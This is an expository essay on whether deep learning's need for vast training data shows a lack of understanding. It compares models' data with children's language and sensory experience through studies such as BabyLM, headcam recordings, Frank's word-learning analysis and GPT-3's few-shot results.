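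The researchers tested whether the model had found Newton's law, under which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance. They fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance.

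For comparison, Vafa and colleagues applied a very simple method to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search then recovered Newton's law every time. This comparison somewhat favors the simple method, because the transformer had to infer masses and velocities from positions alone, and a planet's path reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. They allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance varied within an orbit, and the model got its effect on the force wrong too.

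They tested the model this way because of the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, it says that if any function could have produced the data, no learning method does better on average than any other. A method that learns well from few examples must therefore favour some functions over others, and one can find out which by giving it a small new data set and seeing how it fills in the rest. A model that had absorbed Newton's laws should favour functions of mass, distance and velocity, but this one did not.

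The results for the board game Othello were more mixed. Models trained on the moves of 20 million games nearly always chose legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned about as much of the position as its original task required. The original training still helped with new tasks. A transformer with that training could tell which colour had more pieces with 95.6 percent accuracy, against 75.4 percent for the same network without it.

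Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the model's prior. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn from the data which positions were close together, and it had done so only roughly. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They then measured how accurately they could read physical quantities from its internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

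| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

When the network could see many past positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as the astronomer Kepler would have. With only the last two positions it computed forces, because under Newton's laws those are enough to determine the next. The network that fitted ellipses predicted better over long stretches, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model has found the law. These experiments used a simpler simulation than the original, and researchers may be able to read a quantity from a network that the network would not use in a new task. Still, changing the prior determined which kind of model the network learned.

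Sometimes no learner could identify the underlying rule from the available data. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe an object that circles a centre at distance 1 and speed 1. A force that weakens with the square of the distance can produce exactly this motion, and so can a force that grows in proportion to the distance. Even a perfect recording that never ended would not show which force was acting. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 would, because it would start to fall with an acceleration of 1/4 under the first force and 2 under the second. One informative experiment can therefore teach a learner more than any number of repetitions, which fits Lake and Baroni's experience with "daxy".

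### What failed transfer adds

The critics could accept all of this. Their best reply is that slow learning proves nothing on its own, but the networks in their examples also failed to transfer, and the two together are evidence about what the networks had learned. A network that stores many separate cases and one that starts with a poor prior but eventually finds the rule should both learn slowly, but only the second should cope when the task changes.

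This is a good argument, but it depends mostly on the transfer test. Both kinds of network learn slowly, so slow learning does little to distinguish them. In the orbit study, the evidence against the model is that its formulas for the force were wrong, and they would have been just as wrong if it had needed only a thousandth of the 20 billion tokens.

Needing a lot of data is much stronger evidence that a network lacks understanding when the need returns after a small change to the task. The SCAN networks could already handle "walk twice" and "run twice", but they needed more examples before they could combine "jump" in the same way. In such a case, the amount of data needed for the new task measures how well the network transfers what it learned. The critics often cited this amount alongside the data needed to learn the first task, which is a different quantity.

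### Understanding as a state and as a way of learning

Whether the original training data should count depends on what understanding means. Freeborn proposes criteria that refer only to the finished system, regardless of how many examples it was trained on. The system must contain an adequate model of its subject, and the model must track the relevant property without memorizing it. The model's terms must have stable links to the world, and the system must be able to derive its predictions from the model.

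Freeborn treats memorizing as a failure to compress. The full table for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder" fits in a line. If a system has only memorized, its description gets longer with every new example. But a system can also compress its data by relying on a misleading clue, such as the background of a photograph, so Freeborn adds a test of robustness. The system's predictions should stay roughly the same when something changes that should not affect the answer. The raised paddle in Breakout is close to such a test.

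On this account, understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn's example is planetary motion. Tycho Brahe could interpolate between his observations, Kepler could derive positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force. A network that fits ellipses would then understand something about orbits, though less than Newton did. Freeborn expects deep learning systems to have a "fractured" understanding, reliable in some areas but rarely unified by a few general principles, and the five formulas for gravitation fit that description well. The account is deliberately undemanding and does not require a model of causes, so Lake and colleagues could accept that a system meets it and still find the system lacking.

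One can also define understanding by how a system learns. Lake and colleagues come close to this when they describe learning as building models, and Chollet later defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. On this definition, needing a lot of data counts directly against a system. But saying that a network lacks understanding would then mean roughly that it learns slowly. This alone would not imply that the trained network will break down in new conditions, just as a student who took three years to learn algebra may know it as well as one who took one year.

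The test that Vafa and colleagues used fits partly with both views. They judged a finished model by how it learns a new task from a few examples. This seems the most useful way to use sample efficiency to judge understanding, because it leaves aside how much data the original training took.

### Unequal comparisons

The inference also assumes that the comparison with people is fair, which the philosopher Buckner doubts in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Buckner thinks that an infant's ten minutes with a new toy might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples, rather than the one that common sense might suggest, because human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, the toy looks different from every angle, and the brain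 replays experiences during sleep.

This recount is probably too generous, because successive glimpses of a toy are nearly identical, and if replay in sleep counts as data for the infant, then DQN's repeated use of its stored frames should count for DQN. The recount also doesn't affect the Frostbite comparison, which uses hours of play for both sides. Buckner's other point is harder to answer. People can learn a new written character from one example only after years of reading and writing. Buckner argues that the difference cannot fairly count against neural networks until someone establishes how much experience the human ability depends on.

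Failed transfer also needs to be interpreted carefully. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows and what it shows. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each before concluding that a difference in behaviour reflects a difference in knowledge.

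One of Firestone's examples uses pictures that combine the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People answer "cat", while most convolutional networks of the time answered "elephant". Some researchers took this as a basic difference between human and machine vision. But when other researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture gave no clue to the object, the networks began to answer by shape. They had always been able to use shape, but their earlier training hadn't required it.

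The network that learned addition modulo 113 is an even clearer case. Nanda and colleagues measured its error when they kept only the five frequencies of the rotation algorithm. That error began to fall well before the network's ordinary answers to unseen pairs improved. Someone who saw only those answers would have concluded that it was still memorizing.

Other differences remain when the comparison is fair. Firestone describes a study in which nine convolutional networks had to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same or different. People find this trivial, but all nine networks performed at or close to chance. The same networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching. Blurry vision could not explain the result, and neither could a restricted choice of answers, since people and networks had the same two options. Firestone concludes that the difference was probably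 deep.

One of the critics' experiments is therefore much better evidence of a lack of understanding than the other. DQN's slow progress at Frostbite shows that it started with far less useful knowledge than the professional gamer, but it shows very little about what DQN knew at the end. The failure on "jump" is good evidence that those recurrent networks had not learned a general rule for "twice", subject to Lake and Baroni's own reservation about the test. Neither result supports a conclusion about deep learning in general, because the addition network also learned by small adjustments to its weights and ended up with a general algorithm.

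## How large is the gap between people and machines, and is the comparison fair?

A network with random starting weights has almost none of the useful knowledge that people bring to a new task. To judge how much of the data gap this explains, we need to know how large the gap is. Language is the best place to measure it, because psychologists have estimated how many words people hear and some AI companies publish how many tokens they train their models on.

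### Counting words

The developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated upper and lower bounds for people. A child surrounded by talk hears up to about a million words a month, and a child who hears little talk gets about 100,000. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year. DeepSeek trained one of its V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, and dividing that number by Frank's totals gives these ratios:

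| Person | Words heard or read | Tokens read by the model for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk | 6 million | 5.5 million |
| Five-year-old, much talk | 60 million | 550,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, little talk, no reading | 30 million | 1.1 million |
| Twenty-year-old, much talk, many books | 400 million | 82,500 |

Counting both sides in tokens would lower the ratios, though probably by no more than half. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar result by assuming that a person hears and sees 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. He says this is close to a million times less than the tens to hundreds of trillions of training tokens. That is correct at the top of his range, but with 20 trillion tokens the ratio would be 100,000.

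A current model is trained on very roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person encounters by the age of 20. But this ratio counts the text each learner received, which may be more than it needed. Frank's 2023 comparison used models trained on half a trillion to a trillion tokens. Training sets have since grown more than thirtyfold, and the ratio has grown with them. The extra text taught models things that no single person knows, as well as things that every child knows, so the ratio overstates how much text a model needs to learn ordinary language.

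Developers have also had little reason to use less text. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeating the same text up to four times in training improves a model almost as much as adding the same amount of new text. Developers have usually preferred new text because it makes better use of their computers. This preference might explain a factor of four, which is a small part of the 100,000-fold gap.

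Frank proposed three explanations for the rest of the gap. Evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects and people, or a brain that acquires it quickly. Children can also see and touch the things that words refer to, and they learn language by taking part in conversations. He added that some of the difference might come from the tests, since researchers often give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help.

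### What children see and hear

Yann LeCun made the best-known estimate of how much children see, in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. He calculated that the 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves, each carrying 10 bytes per second, would deliver about 1,150 terabytes in the 16,000 hours that a child is awake during the first four years. A language model's training text, at 10 trillion tokens and 2 bytes per token, took up 20 terabytes. A four-year-old would have received 57 times as much data through the eyes alone.

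The LessWrong essay corrects three of these numbers. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second. This is 10 bits per second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The essay also counts the second eye as adding only a fifth, because the two eyes see nearly the same scene. Finally, it updates the size of the largest published training sets, which had reached about 40 trillion tokens by 2026.

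| | LeCun, up to age 4 | Correction, up to age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per fibre | 80 bits per second | 10 bits per second |
| Time awake | 16,000 hours | about 56,000 hours |
| Visual data | 1,150 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Text, as stored | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
| Text, fully compressed | not estimated | 20 terabytes |
| Visual data divided by text | 57 | 4 as stored, 15 compressed |

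On the corrected figures, a four-year-old has received about 86 terabytes of data, roughly as much as the stored text, and a twelve-year-old has received much more. If all data count equally, children are not efficient learners.

Not all data are likely to count equally. A room looks much the same from one minute to the next, and the essay's author acknowledges that the estimate does not account for this kind of repetition. Patel converts a person's sensory experience up to adulthood into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, without explaining how. By his figure, DeepSeek's model was trained on roughly a hundred to a few thousand times as many tokens as a person receives by adulthood. Depending on how one converts vision into tokens, sensory data could cancel the gap or leave most of it in place.

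Patel answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that the billions of sensory tokens therefore cannot be what makes people smart. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in a comment on the essay, extends the point to people who are both deaf and blind. He recalls that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the data that reach the brain, though he says he did not check this and that the method of counting is controversial.

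If Byrnes is right about the 99 percent, a child born blind receives at most about 3 terabytes by the age of twelve, less than a sixth of the compressed training text. The volume of visual data would then explain very little of the gap. But the essay's author guesses that hearing, touch, balance and body sense together supply about as much data as vision. On that guess, a blind child still receives some 300 terabytes. The argument from blindness shows that people can do without vision, but not that they could learn language from words alone. Nobody has ever had to, since even a deafblind person can handle a cup while learning the word for it.

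This suggests that the senses matter more for what they teach than for how much data they supply. A child who hears "zebra" while looking at a striped animal can already recognize animals and only has to attach a name. A model trained only on text has to learn what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra". Sensory experience could therefore let a child learn each word from many fewer examples, even if most of what the eyes send to the brain is repetition.

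### What evolution could have supplied

Some people object that newborns also start with pretraining, in the form of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold the result. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes.

The human genome is too small for evolution to have stored anything like a trained set of weights in it. It has about 3 billion letters, and since there are only four kinds of letter, each takes two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells that are most like the weights of a network. Even if the genome described nothing but synapses, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 of them.

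The genome could still hold a very good prior, because a prior can be short. The prior of a convolutional network, for example, takes only a few lines of code. Patel roughly agrees. He thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it, and that the equivalent of training the weights happens within a lifetime.

The LessWrong essay describes an experiment in which data generated by a little code prepared a network for language. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on grids of cells that change step by step according to simple random rules. To predict the next step, the model had to infer the rule from earlier steps. After about 160 million tokens of this wordless data, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as an unprepared model. It also did better than a model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The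 code for such grids would fit easily into a genome. But this saving is tiny compared with the gap between people and machines, so the experiment supports the idea that evolution supplied a prior but doesn't show that the prior could explain most of the gap.

Built-in drives are another candidate. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for company may direct children toward experiences that teach them a lot. Programs rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations have learned games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that a program acting at random almost never scores. Such a drive takes little code, but according to the essay, the subtler human drives took a very long time to evolve and may be hard to reproduce.

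Patel has another reply, which doesn't depend on the genome. If pretraining on trillions of tokens does for a model what evolution did for people, the trained model should need about as little training as an educated adult to learn each further skill. A programmer can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. Patel says models need far more help, because AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking guides for each skill, and the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

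Comparing the data for one new skill is fairer than comparing total word counts, but less exact. Companies may buy more examples than a model needs, because selling the skill to millions of customers repays the cost. Patel's account of hired experts also leaves out that a trained model can sometimes pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its input.

### What adults bring to a game

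Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on earlier knowledge by making that knowledge useless. According to the LessWrong essay, they built a simple platform game, in which a figure climbs ladders and avoids dangers, and then changed its appearance but not the underlying game. One version replaced the meaningful objects with plain blocks, so nothing looked like a key or a monster. Others added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made things that worked the same way look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull in the wrong direction.

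Single changes of this kind slowed people considerably. When the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once, players took over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing which moves worked.

The researchers also tested a program that learned by trial and error, with a reward for curiosity, on a smaller game of the same type. Hiding the meaning of the objects, adding distractions and disguising the surfaces made little difference to how fast it learned, because it started with no information about what a ladder was for. It learned more slowly when similar things no longer looked alike.

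Familiar appearances were therefore worth at least a factor of ten to people in this game. DQN needed about 460 times as many hours on Frostbite as the professional gamer had practised, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the games differ. Even in the hardest version, people kept many abilities, such as seeing shapes, finding their way around and expecting objects to stay where they are. The factor of ten is therefore a minimum for the value of what adults know, and no experiment can remove all of that knowledge.

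Researchers can, however, give such knowledge to a machine. A reader of the LessWrong essay pointed to a program that learned Atari-style games nearly as fast as people after its designers built in general ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals. One commenter took this as evidence that people learn quickly because of their prior knowledge, and that their learning method may be ordinary. Another objected that the program did not use deep learning, so it is not evidence about why deep learning is slow. The result does show that good prior knowledge is enough for fast learning in these games, but not whether a deep network could acquire that knowledge from experience, or how much data and computation that would take.

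### Learning to drive

Driving is a useful test of these arguments because critics and defenders of deep learning use the same facts. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. The LessWrong essay gives about 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla's customers using its supervised self-driving software. Tesla's total is about 17 million times the teenager's.

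The essay's author considers this comparison unfair because teenagers start driving lessons after almost two decades of learning how objects move and how people behave. On this view, the few dozen hours of lessons are a short round of fine-tuning.

Patel counts the teenager's earlier years and still finds that machines need at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as people. His estimate is about right for Tesla. Sixteen years contain some 93,000 waking hours, at 16 hours a day, and driving 10 billion miles at 30 miles an hour takes 333 million hours, about 3,600 times as long. For Waymo the ratio is only about 70. Both figures are loose, because a company may not train on every mile its cars drive, and Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles. But counting the teenager's earlier life removes most of the original gap, which for Tesla shrinks from a ratio of 17 million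 to a few thousand.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with Waymo's training data. But he argues that no existing learning method could do what the teenager does, even with the same experience. A program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then practise in a real car for 30 hours. If any known general method could turn this into a competent driver, Byrnes thinks, someone would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

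The essay's author doubts that it would have been easier. The network that steers a Tesla must fit in 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. Larger networks tend to need less data, so a small one in a car may need more driving experience than a large one. The author gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Byrnes rejects explanations based on the size of the car's computer or the cost of training.

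The author and Byrnes agree more than this exchange suggests. The author concedes that some ideas are still missing, particularly about how a program can keep learning from new experience, but expects them to resemble current methods. Byrnes expects the missing method to be quite different. Nobody has built Byrnes's imaginary driver, which is some evidence for his view, but the reason could be either that the method is missing or that it is too expensive to try. Comparing the mileage of people and machines can't settle the matter either, since both writers accept that people start with a large advantage.

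### Models that read no more than a child

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to limit the model's data. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the number a child has encountered by age 12. A smaller track allows 10 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models from that year's round.

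The models did best on grammar. One of the tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs that differ in a single detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". Some models trained on no more than 100 million words scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights trained on trillions, so nearly all the extra text was unnecessary for this ability.

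The same models scored below people on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, they scored close to chance. The organisers had also hoped to test the models with written prompts instead of fine-tuning, but found that in-context learning did not develop reliably with so little data. They cite earlier work in which a mechanism needed for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

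The size of the gap depends heavily on the ability in question. It is small for choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It is larger for in-context learning, which begins to appear at roughly 25 to 50 times the BabyLM limit. That is far more language than a child hears, but thousands of times less than current models are trained on. Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

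The challenge also provides a rough test of Frank's other explanations. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics puts great weight on the active and social side of learning. The institute's *Brains over Bots* (2025) estimates that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. In it, Rowland describes children who crawl toward new toys, put things in their mouths and point at what interests them. In the challenge's third round, some models could learn from a larger model that corrected or scored what they wrote. The best of these beat the organisers' interactive model, but Charpentier and colleagues conclude that this kind of feedback is not yet as effective as training on ordinary text. Another track, which offered images with captions, attracted only one entry, and it did worse than the models the organisers had supplied.

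These are weak tests of what children do, because a score from another language model is a poor substitute for a parent who notices what a child is looking at, and the organisers' restrictions on how models could process the images may have held the models back. The results still make it unlikely that adding pictures or feedback to an otherwise standard model will remove the gap. Presenting simpler sentences first, a popular idea in every round, has not consistently helped either. The most effective changes were to the network's design and to what it had to predict. Even so, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers had entered for comparison.

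Critics of the challenge doubt that its data are much like a child's. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that most models train on their text 3 to 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Speech to children made up only about 10 percent of the second-round winner's training data, and one third-round winner's data included none. They also find that models trained on realistic amounts of text generally still score below humans on syntax tests.

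Training models on data closer to what children hear might not help them much. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared models trained on speech to children with models trained on Wikipedia in English, French and German, and found no consistent advantage for the speech. The way parents talk, at least in transcribed form, does not seem to explain why children need less data.

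Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. BabyLM's fourth round, in 2026, added a track for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese.

### One child's experience at a time

A few researchers have trained models on what individual children saw and heard. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy named Sam wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, as Scientific American reported. The footage covers about 1 percent of his waking life in that period. The model learned to match the words spoken to Sam with what the camera showed at the time.

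The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures and asked it to choose the matching picture, as psychologists do with infants. According to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*, it was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For some words it also recognised objects that looked quite different from those in the video. A general learning method can therefore learn the meanings of some everyday nouns from very little data, without built-in knowledge of language.

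Vong explains in PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child* (2024) that the model received written transcripts, so unlike Sam, it never had to find the boundaries between words in a stream of sound. In other ways it had less to work with than Sam, since it was given still images and could not reach for anything. Recognising a ball among four pictures is also only a small part of knowing a language.

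*The Richness of Experience*, by Uri Hasson of Princeton and his colleagues (2026), draws on almost continuous recordings of children's homes over their first 1,000 days. The researchers trained a separate model for each of eight children, using the sound without transcripts, as Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in the Russian science magazine N + 1. One part of the model cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict what would come next. The models processed each day's recordings in their original order, then went over them again at the end of the day, in imitation of what the brain seems to do during sleep.

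After about one simulated year, the models could tell the sounds of English apart. They then learned several thousand words at almost the same pace as real children. Models that heard only part of the recordings learned far fewer words. So did models without the nightly repetition, even when they heard a lot each day.

This is the strongest evidence that a child's own data can be enough for a neural network, at least for learning to recognise words. It suggests that the gap in early word learning depends partly on how a model processes its data. The nightly repetition uses more computation to help the model learn more from each sentence, without adding new experience. Recognising words is still far from using them to reason or converse.

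Text models trained on single families show where the difficulty lies. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, ranging from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens each. The table gives the results for one type of model, trained on one family at a time or on all the families together:

| Test | One family, average | All 20 families | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
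| Tokens in training | 142,000 | 2.8 million | |
| Grammar | 55.2% | 67.1% | 50% |
| Passing properties from a category to its members | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Knowledge of the world | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50% |

With twenty times as much speech, the model learned a fair amount of grammar and almost nothing about the world. BabyLM found the same division with much more data. A toddler knows that a cup falls when someone lets go of it, but few people say so aloud. The failure fits the idea that children get this knowledge through their senses, while a text model needs a very large number of sentences to learn it. It doesn't prove the idea, because these transcripts contain far fewer words than a three-year-old has heard.

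In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) later trained 144 models on samples of 100,000 words from 16 children's homes. Each child's models predicted new speech from that home better than speech from the other homes. About 95 percent of this advantage came from words missing from the training sample, although these were only 6 percent of the words in the test. A much simpler program, which counts sequences of up to five words, produced nearly the same pattern of similarities between homes (a correlation of 0.91).

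At this scale, much of what a network learns from a child's surroundings is which words and short phrases are common there. This is close to what the critics meant by pattern matching. The finding comes from small models trained on very little data, and it doesn't show what the same kind of network would learn from more.

### Children's learning speeds up

The most direct comparison so far measures how the value of each additional word changes as a learner gains experience. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Their parents had completed a checklist at least three times, marking the words their child said.

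Frank begins with a simple picture in which each word is a bucket and each time the child hears it adds a drop. The child learns the word when the bucket is full. To allow for differences between children and between words, he writes the probability that child *i* says word *j* as

P = exp(θᵢ − δⱼ) / (1 + exp(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here δⱼ is the difficulty of the word and θᵢ is the ability of the child. Ability grows with age, *t*, according to

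θᵢ(*t*) = ξᵢ + κᵢ log(*t*/*a*₀) + log *H*

ξᵢ is the child's basic efficiency, *a*₀ is a reference age of 18 months, and *H* is a constant for the hours the child spends awake. The important term is the exponent κ. If κ is 1, a child learns the same amount from the same amount of talk at any age, and the odds that the child says a given word rise in proportion to age. If κ is greater than 1, an older child learns more from the same amount of talk.

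In the five sets of records, the average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. An example shows how far this is from 1. Suppose that a child has a 10 percent chance of saying a certain word at 18 months. The formula then gives these chances at later ages:

| Age | κ = 1 | κ = 10.6 | κ = 13.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 24 months | 13% | 70% | 84% |
| 30 months | 16% | 96% | 99% |

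With κ fixed at 1, the best-fitting model predicted that children would not learn many early words until adolescence. In the fitted distribution of individual differences, 99.5 percent of children were above 1. Frank also estimated how many times children had heard each word by the age at which half of them said it, and this number fell steeply as that age rose. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

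Frank trained GPT-2 models, which have 124 million weights, on 24 million words from conversations with children, about as much language as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how quickly each of several hundred common words became predictable during training, on the same scale as the children's κ. The values clustered around 1. Since those models went over the same text many times, he also trained 180 models from scratch on between half a million and 24 million words. They did not accelerate either. When he applied this word-by-word method to the children, their values were still high.

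The models followed a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size or its amount of training data. In this case the error was

*L* = *E* + *B*/*D*^β

where *D* is the number of words, *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and *B* and β are constants fitted to the results. Frank found a β of about 0.32. Each doubling of the data therefore removed about a fifth of the error that more data could still remove, however much the model had read before. The corresponding share for children rose as they got older. That last comparison is not independent evidence, because Frank calculated the children's share from the same fitted model that already contained their high κ.

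He suggests two main causes for the acceleration. One is that children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) combined data from many studies and found that word recognition improves continuously up to the age of five and is closely tied to vocabulary. A child who recognises the familiar words in a sentence faster has a better chance of working out the new one. The other possible cause is that children learn how to learn, using what they already know about words, grammar and other people to guess what an unfamiliar word means.

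The study can't tell these causes apart because it fits a statistical model to children's records rather than running an experiment. Parents' reports also record only what a child says, so a child who has understood a word for months but has only just begun to talk will appear to have learned it suddenly. Some of the acceleration may therefore be in speaking rather than understanding. The models also faced a different task, since a word counted as learned when they could predict it in context, and they never had to say it to ask for something.

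Frank describes acceleration as a possible explanation for the data gap but does not estimate how much of the gap it accounts for. Hasson's models do not contradict this result, even though their vocabularies grew at nearly the same pace as children's. In the bucket picture, vocabulary can grow faster and faster while every drop stays the same size, because many buckets fill at around the same time. To compare the two studies properly, someone would have to measure whether Hasson's models needed fewer and fewer repetitions for each new word.

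The implications for deep learning depend on why children's learning accelerates. If the cause is mostly a maturing brain, standard language models have no equivalent, because their design stays the same throughout training. But a model might acquire the same ability from enough varied experience if children speed up by learning how to learn. GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words are a poor test of this, since in-context learning usually appears only with far more data than a child receives.

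## What did few-shot learning change in the argument?

In the Frostbite comparison, the person had years of experience and the network started with none. In 2019 researchers, mostly at DeepMind, argued that a network with enough earlier training could also learn quickly. GPT-3 showed this a year later on dozens of language tasks. After that, it was no longer clear what critics could infer from deep learning's need for data.

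### Slow learning that makes fast learning possible

Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, agreed with the critics about the first deep networks that learned games by trial and error, such as DQN. They gave two reasons why these networks learned slowly. Each training step can change the weights only slightly, because a large change would overwrite what the network had already learned. The networks also began with a weak prior, so they had many possibilities to rule out. They argued that neither problem is a permanent feature of deep learning.

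A program can get around the small steps by recording each situation it meets together with the rewards that followed. When it meets a new situation, it looks up the most similar ones in the record, so a single experience can affect its next move. This works only if the program has a good measure of which situations are similar, and the network still learns that measure slowly, through the usual small steps.

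Meta-learning can strengthen a weak prior. The psychologist Harry Harlow had monkeys choose six times between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it, before he replaced the pair. The objects sometimes swapped sides. After many pairs, the monkeys had learned how the task worked. They still had to guess on the first try with a new pair, but after that they chose correctly every time.

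Jane Wang and colleagues got the same pattern from a recurrent network. They trained it on a long series of related problems and changed its weights slowly. The weights could therefore adapt only to what all the problems had in common, not to any one problem. After training, the network could solve a new problem with its weights fixed, because its internal activity carried information about what had happened so far.

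In a simpler task, the network chose between two levers that paid out with unknown probabilities. It found the better lever sooner if the two probabilities had always added up to 1 during its training. From that experience it had acquired the prior that they add up to 1, so each pull gave information about both levers. If the left lever pays 25 percent of the time, for example, the right one must pay 75 percent.

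Botvinick and colleagues concluded that fast learning always depends on earlier, slower learning, and they counted evolution as the slowest. They left open whether such methods would work in environments as rich as the ones people live in. In the lever and object experiments, every new problem was of the same kind as the training problems.

### GPT-3's scores

GPT-3 was a much broader test. OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained it on 300 billion tokens of text, and also trained seven smaller models on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million weights. Brown and colleagues tested these models in three ways. In the zero-shot setting, the model received only an instruction. In the one-shot setting, it also received one worked example, and in the few-shot setting it received as many as would fit in its input of 2,048 tokens. GPT-3 gave these percentages of correct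 answers:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

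The effect of the examples varied by task. Without any examples, GPT-3 beat the 60.5 percent scored on TriviaQA by the best fine-tuned model that also answered from memory. It had learned the facts in pretraining, and the examples added little. On LAMBADA, where the previous record was 68.0 percent, the examples mainly showed that the answer had to be exactly one word. A single example was not enough to show this, and GPT-3 did worse with one than with none.

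The task of removing stray symbols is better evidence that GPT-3 could learn something from its input. It had to turn strings like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession", and such puzzles are unlikely to be common in ordinary text. GPT-3 rarely managed this from an instruction alone, but with 100 examples it solved about two thirds of the puzzles.

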